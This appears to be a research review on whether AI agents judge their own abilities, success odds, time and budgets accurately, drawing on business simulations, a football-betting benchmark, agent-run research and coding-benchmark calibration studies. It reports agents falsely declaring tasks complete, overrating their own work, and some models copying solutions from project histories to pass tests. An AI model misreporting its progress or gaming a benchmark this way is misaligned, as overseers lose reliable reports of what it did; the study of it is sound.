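This is a clear case of an agent crediting itself with abilities it doesn't have. The Village's agents gave up their imaginary rooms and payments after a few messages from the organisers, but the facts alone weren't enough to correct Claudius, which recovered with the help of another false belief. The shop lost money because Claudius set bad prices and gave in to customers. An agent that knew it was software could have made the same mistakes, so the episode doesn't explain the losses. The evidence also comes from only one agent in one shop.

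A shopkeeping agent benefits from knowing its physical limits mainly because it can then ask for help with tasks it can't do. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents were running seven real vending machines in company offices by August 2025, and Andon Labs would restock a machine for a fee if its agent asked.

The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes newer models, new shops in New York and London, and more tools, including software for keeping customer records. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the phase went on. But Anthropic kept changing the set-up and says there is no clean line between the phases, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the tools. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* adds that customers could still manipulate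 the agent and that legal problems remained. The agent was still not a very good judge of what it should agree to, even though the shop had become profitable.

### Food trucks and loans

Tech Trenches' *The Autonomy Illusion* describes FoodTruck Bench, which gives each agent $2,000 and a virtual food truck in Austin. For 30 simulated days, the agent chooses locations, sets prices, buys stock and hires staff. It can also borrow money. The conversation restarts every morning, so the agent has to rely on a written knowledge base. Of the 12 models, 8 went bankrupt. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a return of 2,376%.

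The news site AI-Radar reports that every model that took out a loan failed, and suggests that the models had difficulty managing debt. But some agents may have borrowed because they were already failing. An agent that borrows while its truck is making money, and then fails because of the repayments, has overestimated what it could earn, whereas one that borrows because it can't pay its staff was already in trouble. Bad managers might also be more likely to borrow, and more likely to fail with or without a loan.

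The correlation fits each of these explanations equally well, and with only 12 models, it would have been much weaker if a couple of the borrowers had survived. Knowing the agents' cash and sales on the day they borrowed would help tell the explanations apart. A better test would be to repeat the runs with loans switched off. If the same models still went bankrupt, borrowing wasn't the cause.

GLM-5 went bankrupt after 28 days, with staff costs at 67% of its revenue. AI-Radar reports that it had diagnosed every problem correctly and stored 123 notes, but did not act on its analysis. Gemini 3 Flash Thinking got stuck in endless decision loops in every test.

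In CEO-Bench, a still longer trial from Princeton University, agents run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that a simple rule without any AI beat nearly all of the agents. This suggests that their strategy was poor, since they could get at least as much information about the company as the rule had. An agent with a realistic view of its business sense would have been wise to follow a similarly simple rule.

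### Betting on a football season

An agent's bets reveal more about its opinion of itself than its prices or orders do. Betting against a bookmaker makes sense only if the agent's estimate is better than the bookmaker's, so the size of the bet shows how much the agent trusts its own forecast. Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts that work in a similar way, except that a bettor also chooses the stake.

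In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), agents bet on matches throughout the 2023–24 English Premier League season. They received three decades of match records and the bookmakers' real odds, wrote their own prediction programs, and saw the results after each of about 120 matchdays. They had to place at least one bet per matchday, though a penny was enough. The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, so an agent with no advantage would lose roughly five pence per pound staked.

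The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much to stake. If a bet wins with probability p and pays a profit of r pounds for each pound staked, the formula gives the share of one's money to bet as

f = (r × p − (1 − p)) / r.

On the first matchday, Claude Opus 4.6 had £220 and considered betting on Burnley, a newly promoted team, to beat the champions, Manchester City. The odds on Burnley paid £7 profit per pound, which implies a 12.5% chance of winning. The agent's program put the chance at 40.1%, so the staking formula gives f = (7 × 0.401 − 0.599) / 7, or about 32% of its money. The agent used only a quarter of that, about 8%, and staked £17. Burnley lost. The staking rule was sound, and the bet resulted entirely from the overconfident forecast. With the bookmaker's 12.5%, the formula gives a stake of zero.

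Grady and colleagues ran five models five times each. Two people and Dixon-Coles, an old statistical model, bet on the same season.

| Bettor | Runs | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | 5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |
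| Person experienced in football models | 1 | +5.1% | – | – |
| AI researcher new to betting | 1 | −4.3% | – | – |
| Dixon-Coles model | 1 | −15.4% | – | – |

Every model lost money on average, though 3 of the 25 runs made a profit. Grady and colleagues write that Dixon-Coles beat all the models, but by their own figures it beat three of the five. One season is a small sample, and luck matters a great deal. When Grady and colleagues resampled the results of Claude Opus 4.6, about a third of the simulated seasons ended in profit. Even the human expert's strategy had a 38% chance of losing money by its own estimates. More runs would be expensive, since one run of a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000.

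Few people have an advantage over a bookmaker, so an agent can't be blamed for lacking one. But an agent that knew it had no advantage could have bet pennies all season and kept nearly all its money. One GPT-5.4 run came close to doing this. It found that its predictions were slightly worse than the market's and switched to penny bets for 60% of the matchdays. Much of what the other agents lost, compared with betting pennies all season, came from overrating their own forecasts. Most agents had tested their programs on past seasons and found an apparent profit that vanished when they bet for real.

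An agent that overrates its forecasts does less harm if it keeps its bets small. The most profitable Opus run relied on a program that had returned 9,858% in testing because the agent had accidentally trained it on the test data. The agent capped each bet at 8% of its money and finished 21.5% ahead.

Poor strategy explains another part of the losses. On a 52-point checklist of good practice, written with help from experts at betting funds, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average score among the models, 26.5%, while the human expert's strategy scored 73.1%. Access to more than 30 research papers made no improvement. When Grady and colleagues gave Opus the checklist, its score rose to 55% and its average loss shrank to 0.7%. There were only three such runs, and Opus's results varied widely anyway, but the improvement suggests that the model could carry out a much better strategy than it chose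 for itself.

Agents also failed to do what they had decided to do. In 7 of the 25 runs, an agent wrote code for the Kelly formula and never used it when placing bets. In one GLM-5 run, the agent wrote three documents in which it correctly attributed its losses to using a fixed 25% estimate for draws and overrating home teams, but it changed neither. In several Opus runs, the agent noticed that its program was wrong about the promoted teams but followed it anyway, reasoning that this was its method. The instructions may have encouraged this, since agents risked a ban if they departed from a rule-based strategy. However, the instructions didn't forbid fixing the rules, and in one Opus run, the agent lost £28 on the first day, rebuilt its program to rely more on the bookmakers' odds, and almost broke even.

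In 8 of the 25 runs, the agent also misjudged its progress, declaring the task complete while the season was still going on. One Kimi K2.5 run did this 39 times as its money fell from £220 to £40. At least some of Kimi's trouble was plain inability, because it kept sending badly formed commands, one of which accidentally staked 98% of its money on a single match.

### Research projects

Research can't be scored by a bank balance, as a business can, so *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used expert reviewers. An agent was given the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers who had written those papers then reviewed what the agent wrote. One question was whether changes to a model's weights can be used to measure and control its personality traits. The other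 was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and extra money to rent graphics processors. They did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments, and typeset complete papers. Before the trial, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen.

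The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the personality paper, the agent picked five traits by hand. It trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, which is close to circular. In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both papers also exceeded the page limit.

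The agents knew that their papers were weak. Each could send its draft to a separate reviewing agent that saw only the document, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It also raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. When the agents submitted their papers at the first deadline, they reported the verdict as a "weak reject" and listed what they would do with more time. They were somewhat lenient on themselves, because the experts' verdicts were harsher and both agents made too much of a favourable review from the most lenient outside tool. It is also unclear how well the reviewing agent could tell good papers from bad ones, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

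The task required a paper and gave no option to decline, so handing in a weak one isn't evidence of overconfidence. The more interesting failure is that both agents responded to criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until the papers were honest but dull, instead of starting again with a better design. The agent working on the detector had discarded six approaches within fourteen hours and never returned to the question, though more than 100 hours remained. This looks like a recognition-action gap, but the agents may have lacked the ability to think of a better design. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call the failure a lack of creativity, poor judgement, or getting locked into an early belief.

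The agents more clearly misjudged their resources. They could check their remaining time and money at any time, yet both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. The agent on the personality paper planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have learned from human writing how much a person gets done in a day and underestimate how much more they can do.

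It is less certain that this misjudgement caused the papers to fail. The organisers extended the deadline by 24 hours, and the agents still couldn't produce a paper that their own reviewer would accept. One agent spent nine of those hours testing a new method that failed. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that more time would have produced longer papers with the same flaws. However, an extra day at the end is a poor substitute for a longer search at the beginning, when the agents still had several ideas that the experts considered promising.

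The evidence comes from two research questions and five runs, two of them pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers are also known to doubt that AI will soon automate its own development. Bias is unlikely to fully explain the rejections, because the reviewing agent, which had no stake in the question, found many of the same faults.

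The fifth run tested whether the harness was to blame. Kirgis and colleagues gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and added a loop that sent the agent back to work with a fresh review whenever it stopped early. The agent found a more realistic dataset than Opus had used, but its experiments were again too small and its paper contributed nothing new. It also used all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

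## Experiments that ask models to predict their own success

In the football trial, the size of an agent's bets roughly showed how much it trusted its own forecasts. Researchers can measure this more precisely by asking a model how likely it is to succeed at a task, letting it try, and comparing its forecasts with the results over many tasks. The comparison shows the model's overconfidence and its discrimination, which is how well its forecasts separate successes from failures.

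Most earlier studies asked models how sure they were of an answer they had already given. Barkan and colleagues asked models before they answered, because an agent deciding whether to take on a job has no answer yet. The first experiment used short coding problems, the second added money, and the third used tasks that need many steps.

### Forecasts on short coding problems

BigCodeBench is a set of 1,140 Python problems, each solved by writing a single function. Barkan and colleagues showed a model each problem and asked it to estimate, without solving the problem, its chance of getting it right in one attempt. The model wrote the function in a separate conversation. The researchers warned the model in the prompt that failing a problem it had claimed it could solve would be a very serious mistake, but they didn't mention overconfidence. They turned off hidden reasoning so that the model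 couldn't work out the solution before giving its forecast.

Every model tested from the Llama, GPT and Claude families overestimated its success rate. Most were still somewhat better than chance at telling which problems they would solve and which they would fail.

Among the Claude models, more capable models were steadily less overconfident, and they also seemed better at discriminating between tasks they would complete and tasks they would fail. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. However, the least capable Claude models discriminated poorly, and most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models. A developer who wanted the model with the best self-knowledge therefore couldn't have relied on capability alone to choose it.

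### Contracts worth a dollar

In the second experiment, a model received nine contract offers in a row. Each contract paid a dollar for a correct function and cost a dollar for a wrong one. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it was told whether its function worked. All of this stayed in its prompt for the next offer.

Barkan and colleagues built the contracts from 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each sequence had nine contracts, and they ran one sequence for each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable problems, so exactly half of the contracts were solvable. Accepting every contract would earn a model nothing on average, as would declining every one. A model that predicted its results perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract. GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5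 came out later and got a slightly modified set of contracts.

GPT 4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more by the end. More capable models tended to learn better from their results, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

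The models that earned more did so mainly by becoming more selective about which contracts they took. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped taking the contracts it rated lowest, but it was no better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones at the end than at the start. A few smaller models got worse at this.

After eight offers, every model still predicted on average that it would succeed more than half the time. That alone doesn't show a serious failure to learn. A forecaster who starts at 80% and gives that belief as much weight as ten past results should still forecast (8 + 4) / 18, or about 67%, after four successes and four failures. The models also saw results only for the contracts they accepted. GPT 4.1 is harder to excuse because its forecasts barely moved even though the prompt told it to treat each failure as a sign of overconfidence.

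Barkan and colleagues then checked whether the models acted on their forecasts. A rational contractor accepts a contract when its chance of success is above some threshold, which may depend on how much it has already won or lost. For each level of winnings, the researchers looked for the threshold that best matched the model's decisions, and the thresholds they found accounted for nearly all of them. At the threshold, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

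p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where p is the threshold, w is the model's winnings so far, and u(w) is how much it values them. Suppose a model with no winnings accepts only contracts it rates above 70%. If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) = −0.7 / 0.3, or about −2.3, so the model treats losing a dollar as more than twice as bad as winning one is good.

All the models were cautious in this way, which explains why a small drop in a model's forecasts could lead it to turn down many more contracts. Their choices made sense given their predictions, but the predictions were too high, so the choices were worse than they could have been.

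This is decent evidence that the forecasts were sincere, but the model had to write its forecast and then its decision on the same line, so the decision may simply have followed from the number it had just written. Also, if a model accepts nearly everything, its decisions will be consistent with a low threshold whatever it believes. Asking for the forecast and the decision in separate conversations would be a stricter test.

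### Forecasts during longer tasks

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. The agent had to change a project's code so that hidden tests would pass. It could make up to 70 tool calls. After each one, and again after submitting its work, it estimated its chance of success. Barkan and colleagues ran five OpenAI models and five Claude models, some with reasoning turned on, and told them in the prompt that the quality of their estimates mattered more than whether they fixed the bug.

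Most models' forecasts did not become more accurate as the agents learned about each task, contrary to what the researchers expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident.

The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on the tasks they would solve, so at first they got better at telling successes from failures. But their confidence also slowly rose on the tasks they would fail, and by the later steps they were worse at telling the two apart than when they started. Several of them regained this ability when asked to reflect on their finished work. Most of the OpenAI models improved as they worked, and the exception was GPT 5.1 with reasoning turned on. Reasoning models generally did no better than the others, and some did worse.

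### Asking a second agent

Kaddour and colleagues used harder tasks and newer models. They randomly selected 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines across about four files, and gave them to GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A run could last about 15 minutes.

The forecasts came from a second agent built on the same model. Before the work began, this second agent could read the project's code but couldn't run or change it. During the work, it read the first agent's trajectory a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished code, either with a prompt to judge whether the fix was correct or with an adversarial prompt to look for bugs first.

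The average forecasts were as follows.

| Model | Actual success | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Ordinary review | Adversarial review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

In an ordinary review, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted that 73% of the fixes would work, but 35% did. Gemini gave near-certain estimates of success before writing any code, so its estimates could differ little between easier and harder tasks.

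For all three models, forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates from an ordinary review of the finished code. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.62 for forecasts and 0.58 for reviews with GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 with Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 with Gemini. This would be surprising, since the reviewing agent could see the code.

In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. The agent that looked at the task beforehand put the chance of success at 45%, because the exact name of a setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. The reviewer saw plausible-looking code and put the chance at 82%, but the code failed. The reviewer's estimate was presumably too high because code can look plausible even when a detail in it is wrong.

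However, the evidence that less information helps is weak. With 100 tasks, the plausible range is 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT's forecasts before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 for its reviews. None of the three differences is statistically significant. They all point the same way, but because the models worked on the same tasks, this is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate experiments would be. The abstract Kaddour and colleagues published on a conference website gives the result without this qualification.

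Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether the reviewers favoured their own model's work. On 25 tasks, GPT rated its own fixes at 74% on average and Gemini's at 51%, a gap partly justified because GPT's fixes did work more often. Gemini rated GPT's fixes at 91% and its own at 72%. Since the reviewers overrated every model's fixes, favouritism can't be the main cause of their overestimates.

### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

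The two studies seem to disagree about how confidence changes during a run. In the first, it rose for the Claude Sonnet models. In the second, it fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's.

Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, in the same conversation, to predict its own success, so it could see its earlier forecasts. Kaddour and colleagues asked an agent that had not done the work to read a half-finished run. Their prompt suggested looking for signs of confusion, which probably made the agent more likely to find some.

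The two studies also differ in when they stopped collecting forecasts. The second study's last forecast came three quarters of the way through, when the code was usually unfinished. Barkan and colleagues kept asking until the agent submitted its work as finished, then carried its last forecast forward to the 70th step. Their averages for the later steps therefore include more and more agents that had already submitted.

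The second study has a similar rise at the end. The forecast for Claude's runs dropped to 17% at the last checkpoint, but a reviewer looking at the finished code put it at 61%. Some of the earlier drop may only have reflected that the work was unfinished.

The models and tasks also differed, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. An experiment could measure this by questioning both the working agent and a newcomer at the same steps of the same runs.

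Changes in confidence were a poor guide to the result. The Sonnet models grew more confident on tasks they went on to fail. In the second study, Claude's forecast fell by an average of 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 points in runs that failed, so a larger drop was a slight sign of success. A supervisor who stopped every run that Claude had doubts about would have discarded a lot of working code.

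### Adversarial review

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points for each model. In one case, an agent tried and failed to make Open Library, a book catalogue, return an extra identifier in its search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a neat one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs traced what happened to the new field, found that another part of the program would drop it, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

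A drop in confidence helps to choose between fixes only if it is larger for the ones that fail. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far each model's forecasts fell for fixes that worked and fixes that failed.

| Model | Drop on working fixes | Drop on failed fixes | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, adversarial review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
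| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

After a second review, GPT lowered its estimates of success across the board. Its expected calibration error, the typical gap between stated and actual success rates, fell from 0.42 to 0.30. But Platt scaling, a routine statistical correction that uses known results to make a model's stated probabilities more realistic, reduced the error to 0.01 without a second review. Even the corrected forecasts wouldn't help much in choosing which fixes to accept, because GPT could hardly distinguish good fixes from bad ones.

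Gemini and Claude seemed to find real faults, since their confidence fell further on the failed fixes than on the successful ones. With so few tasks, this difference could be due to chance (the p-values are 0.18 and 0.09).

Adversarial review also costs more than twice as much, at 52 cents per task compared with 23 cents. Taking the lower of the forecasts made before and after the work is cheaper. This reduced GPT's calibration error nearly as much, to 0.32, but helped Claude less.

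### What overconfidence costs

To see what these gaps mean in money, suppose GPT-5.2-Codex took on the SWE-bench Pro tasks on the terms of Barkan and colleagues' contracts, a dollar won or lost. Nobody has run this experiment, but the arithmetic is simple. The agent believes it will succeed 73% of the time, so it expects to gain

0.73 × $1 − 0.27 × $1 = $0.46

per task. It actually succeeds 35% of the time, so its average result is

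0.35 × $1 − 0.65 × $1 = −$0.30.

Over 100 tasks it expects to make $46 and loses $30. It would decline the work if it knew its real success rate.

The adversarial review wouldn't prevent the loss. At 61%, the agent's forecast still implies a gain of 22 cents per task, so it accepts and loses the same 30 cents. Lower confidence changes the decision only if the forecast drops below the threshold for accepting, as it would for Claude, whose average falls to 47%.

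A larger penalty would also deter the agent. If it believes it has a 73% chance of success, it should accept any contract on which a failure costs less than 0.73 / 0.27, or about $2.70, for each dollar it can win. At its real success rate of 35%, it should accept only if a failure costs less than 0.35 / 0.65, or about 54 cents. It will therefore accept contracts that lose money on average whenever the penalty is between those two amounts. This assumes that the agent is indifferent to risk and forecasts the same 73% chance for every task. A cautious agent would stop somewhat below $2.70, though it would need to be very cautious to stop at 54 cents.

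### Broken tests

All of these calculations assume that the tests correctly identify which fixes work. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public set as suspicious. On closer review, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the set), while experienced software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

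Many of the broken tasks reject good work. Some have tests that require details missing from the instructions, and others have instructions that are misleading or leave out a requirement. An agent that wrote a good fix for one of these tasks and expected it to pass would be counted as overconfident.

If the broken tasks reject every solution, GPT-5.2-Codex's 35 successes all came from the roughly 70 sound tasks. Its success rate on those would be 35 / 70, or 50%, and the gap between forecast and result would shrink from 38 points to 23. The same correction reduces Claude's gap from 34 points to 22 and Gemini's from 55 to 46.

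This correction depends on several assumptions:

- The 100 tasks that Kaddour and colleagues drew contain the same share of broken ones as the full set.
- No fix, however good, ever passes a broken task.
- The agent gave sound and broken tasks the same average forecast.
- Every fix that passed a sound task really was correct.

The second assumption, that the broken tasks rejected every solution, is certainly too strong. OpenAI reports that the best models now pass 80.3% of the tasks, which would be impossible if 30% of them rejected everything. In 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers named the main problem as tests so thin that incomplete work passes. If those tasks accepted every solution and the other broken tasks rejected every solution, GPT would have had about 26 real successes on 66 sound tasks, or 39%, and the gap would be 34 points.

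Pass rates can also be too high because models copy existing solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had taken solutions from the projects' histories. If the agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study did this too, its results understate how overconfident they were about their own programming.

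Broken tests therefore probably account for some of the measured overconfidence but not most of it. To explain the whole gap for GPT, the tests would have to reject correct work on about 52% of the tasks, which would make its success rate on sound tasks 73% (35 of 48). For Gemini, the figure would have to be about 71% of the tasks. Broken tests also explain little of the poor discrimination. On the assumptions above, 15 of GPT's 65 recorded failures would really be successes, and correcting for them would raise the AUROC of its ordinary reviews only from 0.58 to about 0.60.

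The tasks in Barkan and colleagues' third experiment come from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes that set as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training. This would raise success rates and make models look less overconfident than they would on new tasks.

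Any faulty problems in BigCodeBench could also have affected their contract experiment. A problem with a faulty test would tend to defeat every model, so it would be among the 193 that no model had solved. This only partly excuses the models, because the contracts paid for passing the tests, and a model that kept losing money on work that seemed correct should still have predicted further losses.

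### Comparison with people

Neither study tested people, so it is unknown whether agents are more overconfident than software engineers would be. Barkan and colleagues say that testing people on long coding tasks would cost far more than testing them on trivia questions.

Cash and colleagues (2025) asked people and language models to predict their scores on trivia and on interpreting drawings. The models distinguished answers they would get right from ones they would get wrong about as well as the people did, or better. Xu and colleagues (2025) found that models adjusted their confidence less than people do when questions got harder. Neither study involved hours of work with tools.

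Most people are also poorly calibrated, though a small minority are very well calibrated. An agent could therefore match the average engineer and still be a bad judge of which jobs to accept. For someone deciding whether to trust an agent's forecast, the expected gains and losses matter more than whether a person would have made the same mistake. Engineers do have the advantage that they can usually remember how their last few projects went.

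### Later models

Several teams have since studied similar questions in models from 2026. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) applied Barkan and colleagues' method to tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. It compared GLM-5.2, a large model whose weights are public, with two models small enough to run on a laptop. Each model predicted its chance of success from the task description alone. Each also attempted every task 32 times, which measures its success rate much more reliably than a single attempt would.

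| Model | Success on 100 easier tasks | Overconfidence | Success on 89 harder tasks | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

All three models were overconfident, and the strongest was the least overconfident. This is partly because a model that succeeds 73% of the time can't overestimate its success rate by more than 27 points. But GLM-5.2 was also less overconfident than Tmax-9B when their success rates were fairly close. GLM-5.2 succeeded on 62% of the harder tasks and overestimated its success rate by 15 points, while Tmax-9B succeeded on 55% of the easier tasks and overestimated its success rate by 22 points.

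On one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance and succeeded in one of 32 attempts. When it reviewed those attempts afterwards, it rated 31 of them as successes, so on that task its prediction was much more accurate than its review.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) mainly studies how well agents judge and control their running time, but it also includes preliminary work in which agents scored themselves. The agents had to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, then estimate their score out of 100 on a set of hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average, and their estimates were only weakly related to their actual scores on each program. GPT-5.6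 Sol also consistently overestimated its score, sometimes giving itself a mark in the mid-90s when the real one was below 50.

Claude Opus 5 usually rated its own work too low, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 on each of two programs that actually scored 99.5 and 96.7. It is the first leading model in these experiments that appears to mostly underrate its work after finishing it.

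These results do not yet show that Opus 5 is better at judging its own work. Its real marks averaged about 97, so it had almost no room to be overconfident. On the programming language PHP, where Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did badly, each gave itself about 70, but their real marks were 7 and 14.5, not necessarily in that order. An agent that always gave itself between 70 and 90 would look overconfident when its work was poor and modest when its work was excellent, even if it could not tell the difference.

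The same could happen on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.2-Codex's average forecast of 73% was 38 points too high, but a newer model that made the same forecast and passed 80% of the tasks would be slightly underconfident. A shrinking gap between forecast and pass rate is therefore weak evidence of better self-knowledge. A more informative test is whether a model gives higher forecasts for the tasks it passes than for the tasks it fails.

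*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports that four models, asked for their confidence after finishing SWE-bench Verified tasks, had AUROCs between about 0.70 and 0.83, higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 for ordinary reviews in the earlier study by Kaddour and colleagues. Estimates based on the results of similar past runs did at least as well as asking the model, with AUROCs between about 0.78 and 0.85.

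The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because AUROC depends on the tasks. A high score is much easier to get on a mixture of trivial and impossible tasks than on tasks of about equal difficulty. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, points out that when researchers pool forecasts from every step of many runs, a forecast can rank correctly because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because the run is nearly over. In three simulated environments, a predictor that knew only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored about 0.8 or higher.

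An agent needs to predict which tasks it will fail when deciding whether to accept a job, and to tell whether its current attempt is going well when deciding whether to keep going. Hathidara separates these two abilities by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step. Even after training for better calibration, the agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and found it much harder to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Barkan and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues used one run per task for each model, so their scores can't separate the two abilities.

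An agent can also forecast its success accurately without knowing much about itself. According to *Strangers to Themselves*, frontier models' predictions of their own behaviour matched smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. If forecasts of success work the same way, a model may know which tasks are hard for AI systems in general but not which ones are hard for it. That would be consistent with the task on which GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B gave the same forecast but got opposite results. Researchers could test this on a larger scale by checking whether each model's forecasts predict its own results better than they predict another model's results.

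## Measurements of how agents judge time and effort

A forecast of success doesn't include how long the work will take. An agent with a week to run a study needs to know how much of the week has gone, how long the remaining steps will take, and how much money or computing it has left. If it gets these wrong, it may start something it can't finish, or hand in a first draft with five days left. METR's time horizon measures task length without using the agent's own estimates, so it doesn't show whether the agent can judge its remaining time and resources.

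A language model has no direct access to elapsed time. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) explains that a model has learned from its training data how long things take people, and a harness can put the current time in its prompt, but the model can't observe how fast it is generating text. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre processor, 8 seconds over a network and 20 seconds on a home graphics card, and nothing in the prompt shows which applies.

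Most agents can check the time with a tool, but they have to decide to use it. PHP Boy Scout's *Why can't agents tell the time?* (2026) describes an agent that had a 90-minute limit and claimed to have used about 50 minutes when it had used four. The blogger suspects the agent never checked a clock.

### How long a task will take

Garikaparthi asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or a summary, and then timed them. GPT-5's estimates were typically 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's were 3.6 times. The other two, both small open models, tended to underestimate, and their estimates had almost no relation to the actual times. The general overestimate of 4 to 7 times given in the paper's abstract therefore applies only to the two OpenAI models.

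The models could nearly always tell which of two random tasks would take longer, but they did about as well as chance on 26 pairs that Garikaparthi picked to be difficult. GPT-5 got only 2 of 11 right when the harder-looking task was the faster one, which suggests that it was judging by apparent difficulty. However, if all four models had been guessing, at least one would have done this badly about 12% of the time. In one of these pairs, the tasks took 9.4 and 10.1 seconds, a difference that would hardly matter when planning long tasks.

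Ofengenden and Andriushchenko studied much longer tasks. In early experiments, also described in the August 2026 blog post *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, they asked agents to estimate how many minutes they would need to rebuild a program. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex both tended to answer about an hour and a half, regardless of the program. Opus's forecasts averaged 99 minutes and its runs averaged 85, so it looked well calibrated, but only because its runs happened to take about an hour and a half. GPT-5.5's forecasts averaged 72 minutes and its runs averaged 17.5.

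To measure how far forecasts follow the real length of a task, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted the line

log F = α + β log T,

where F is the forecast and T is the runtime. If β is 1, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long. For Opus 4.8, β was 0.24, so the forecast would be only 1.7 times as long.

The main experiment used newer models and 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to research projects. Each agent made its forecast in one session and did the task in another, with no time limit.

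| Agent | Median forecast | Median runtime | Forecasts that were too long | Average ratio of forecast to runtime | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 1.3 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 1.4 | 1.12 |
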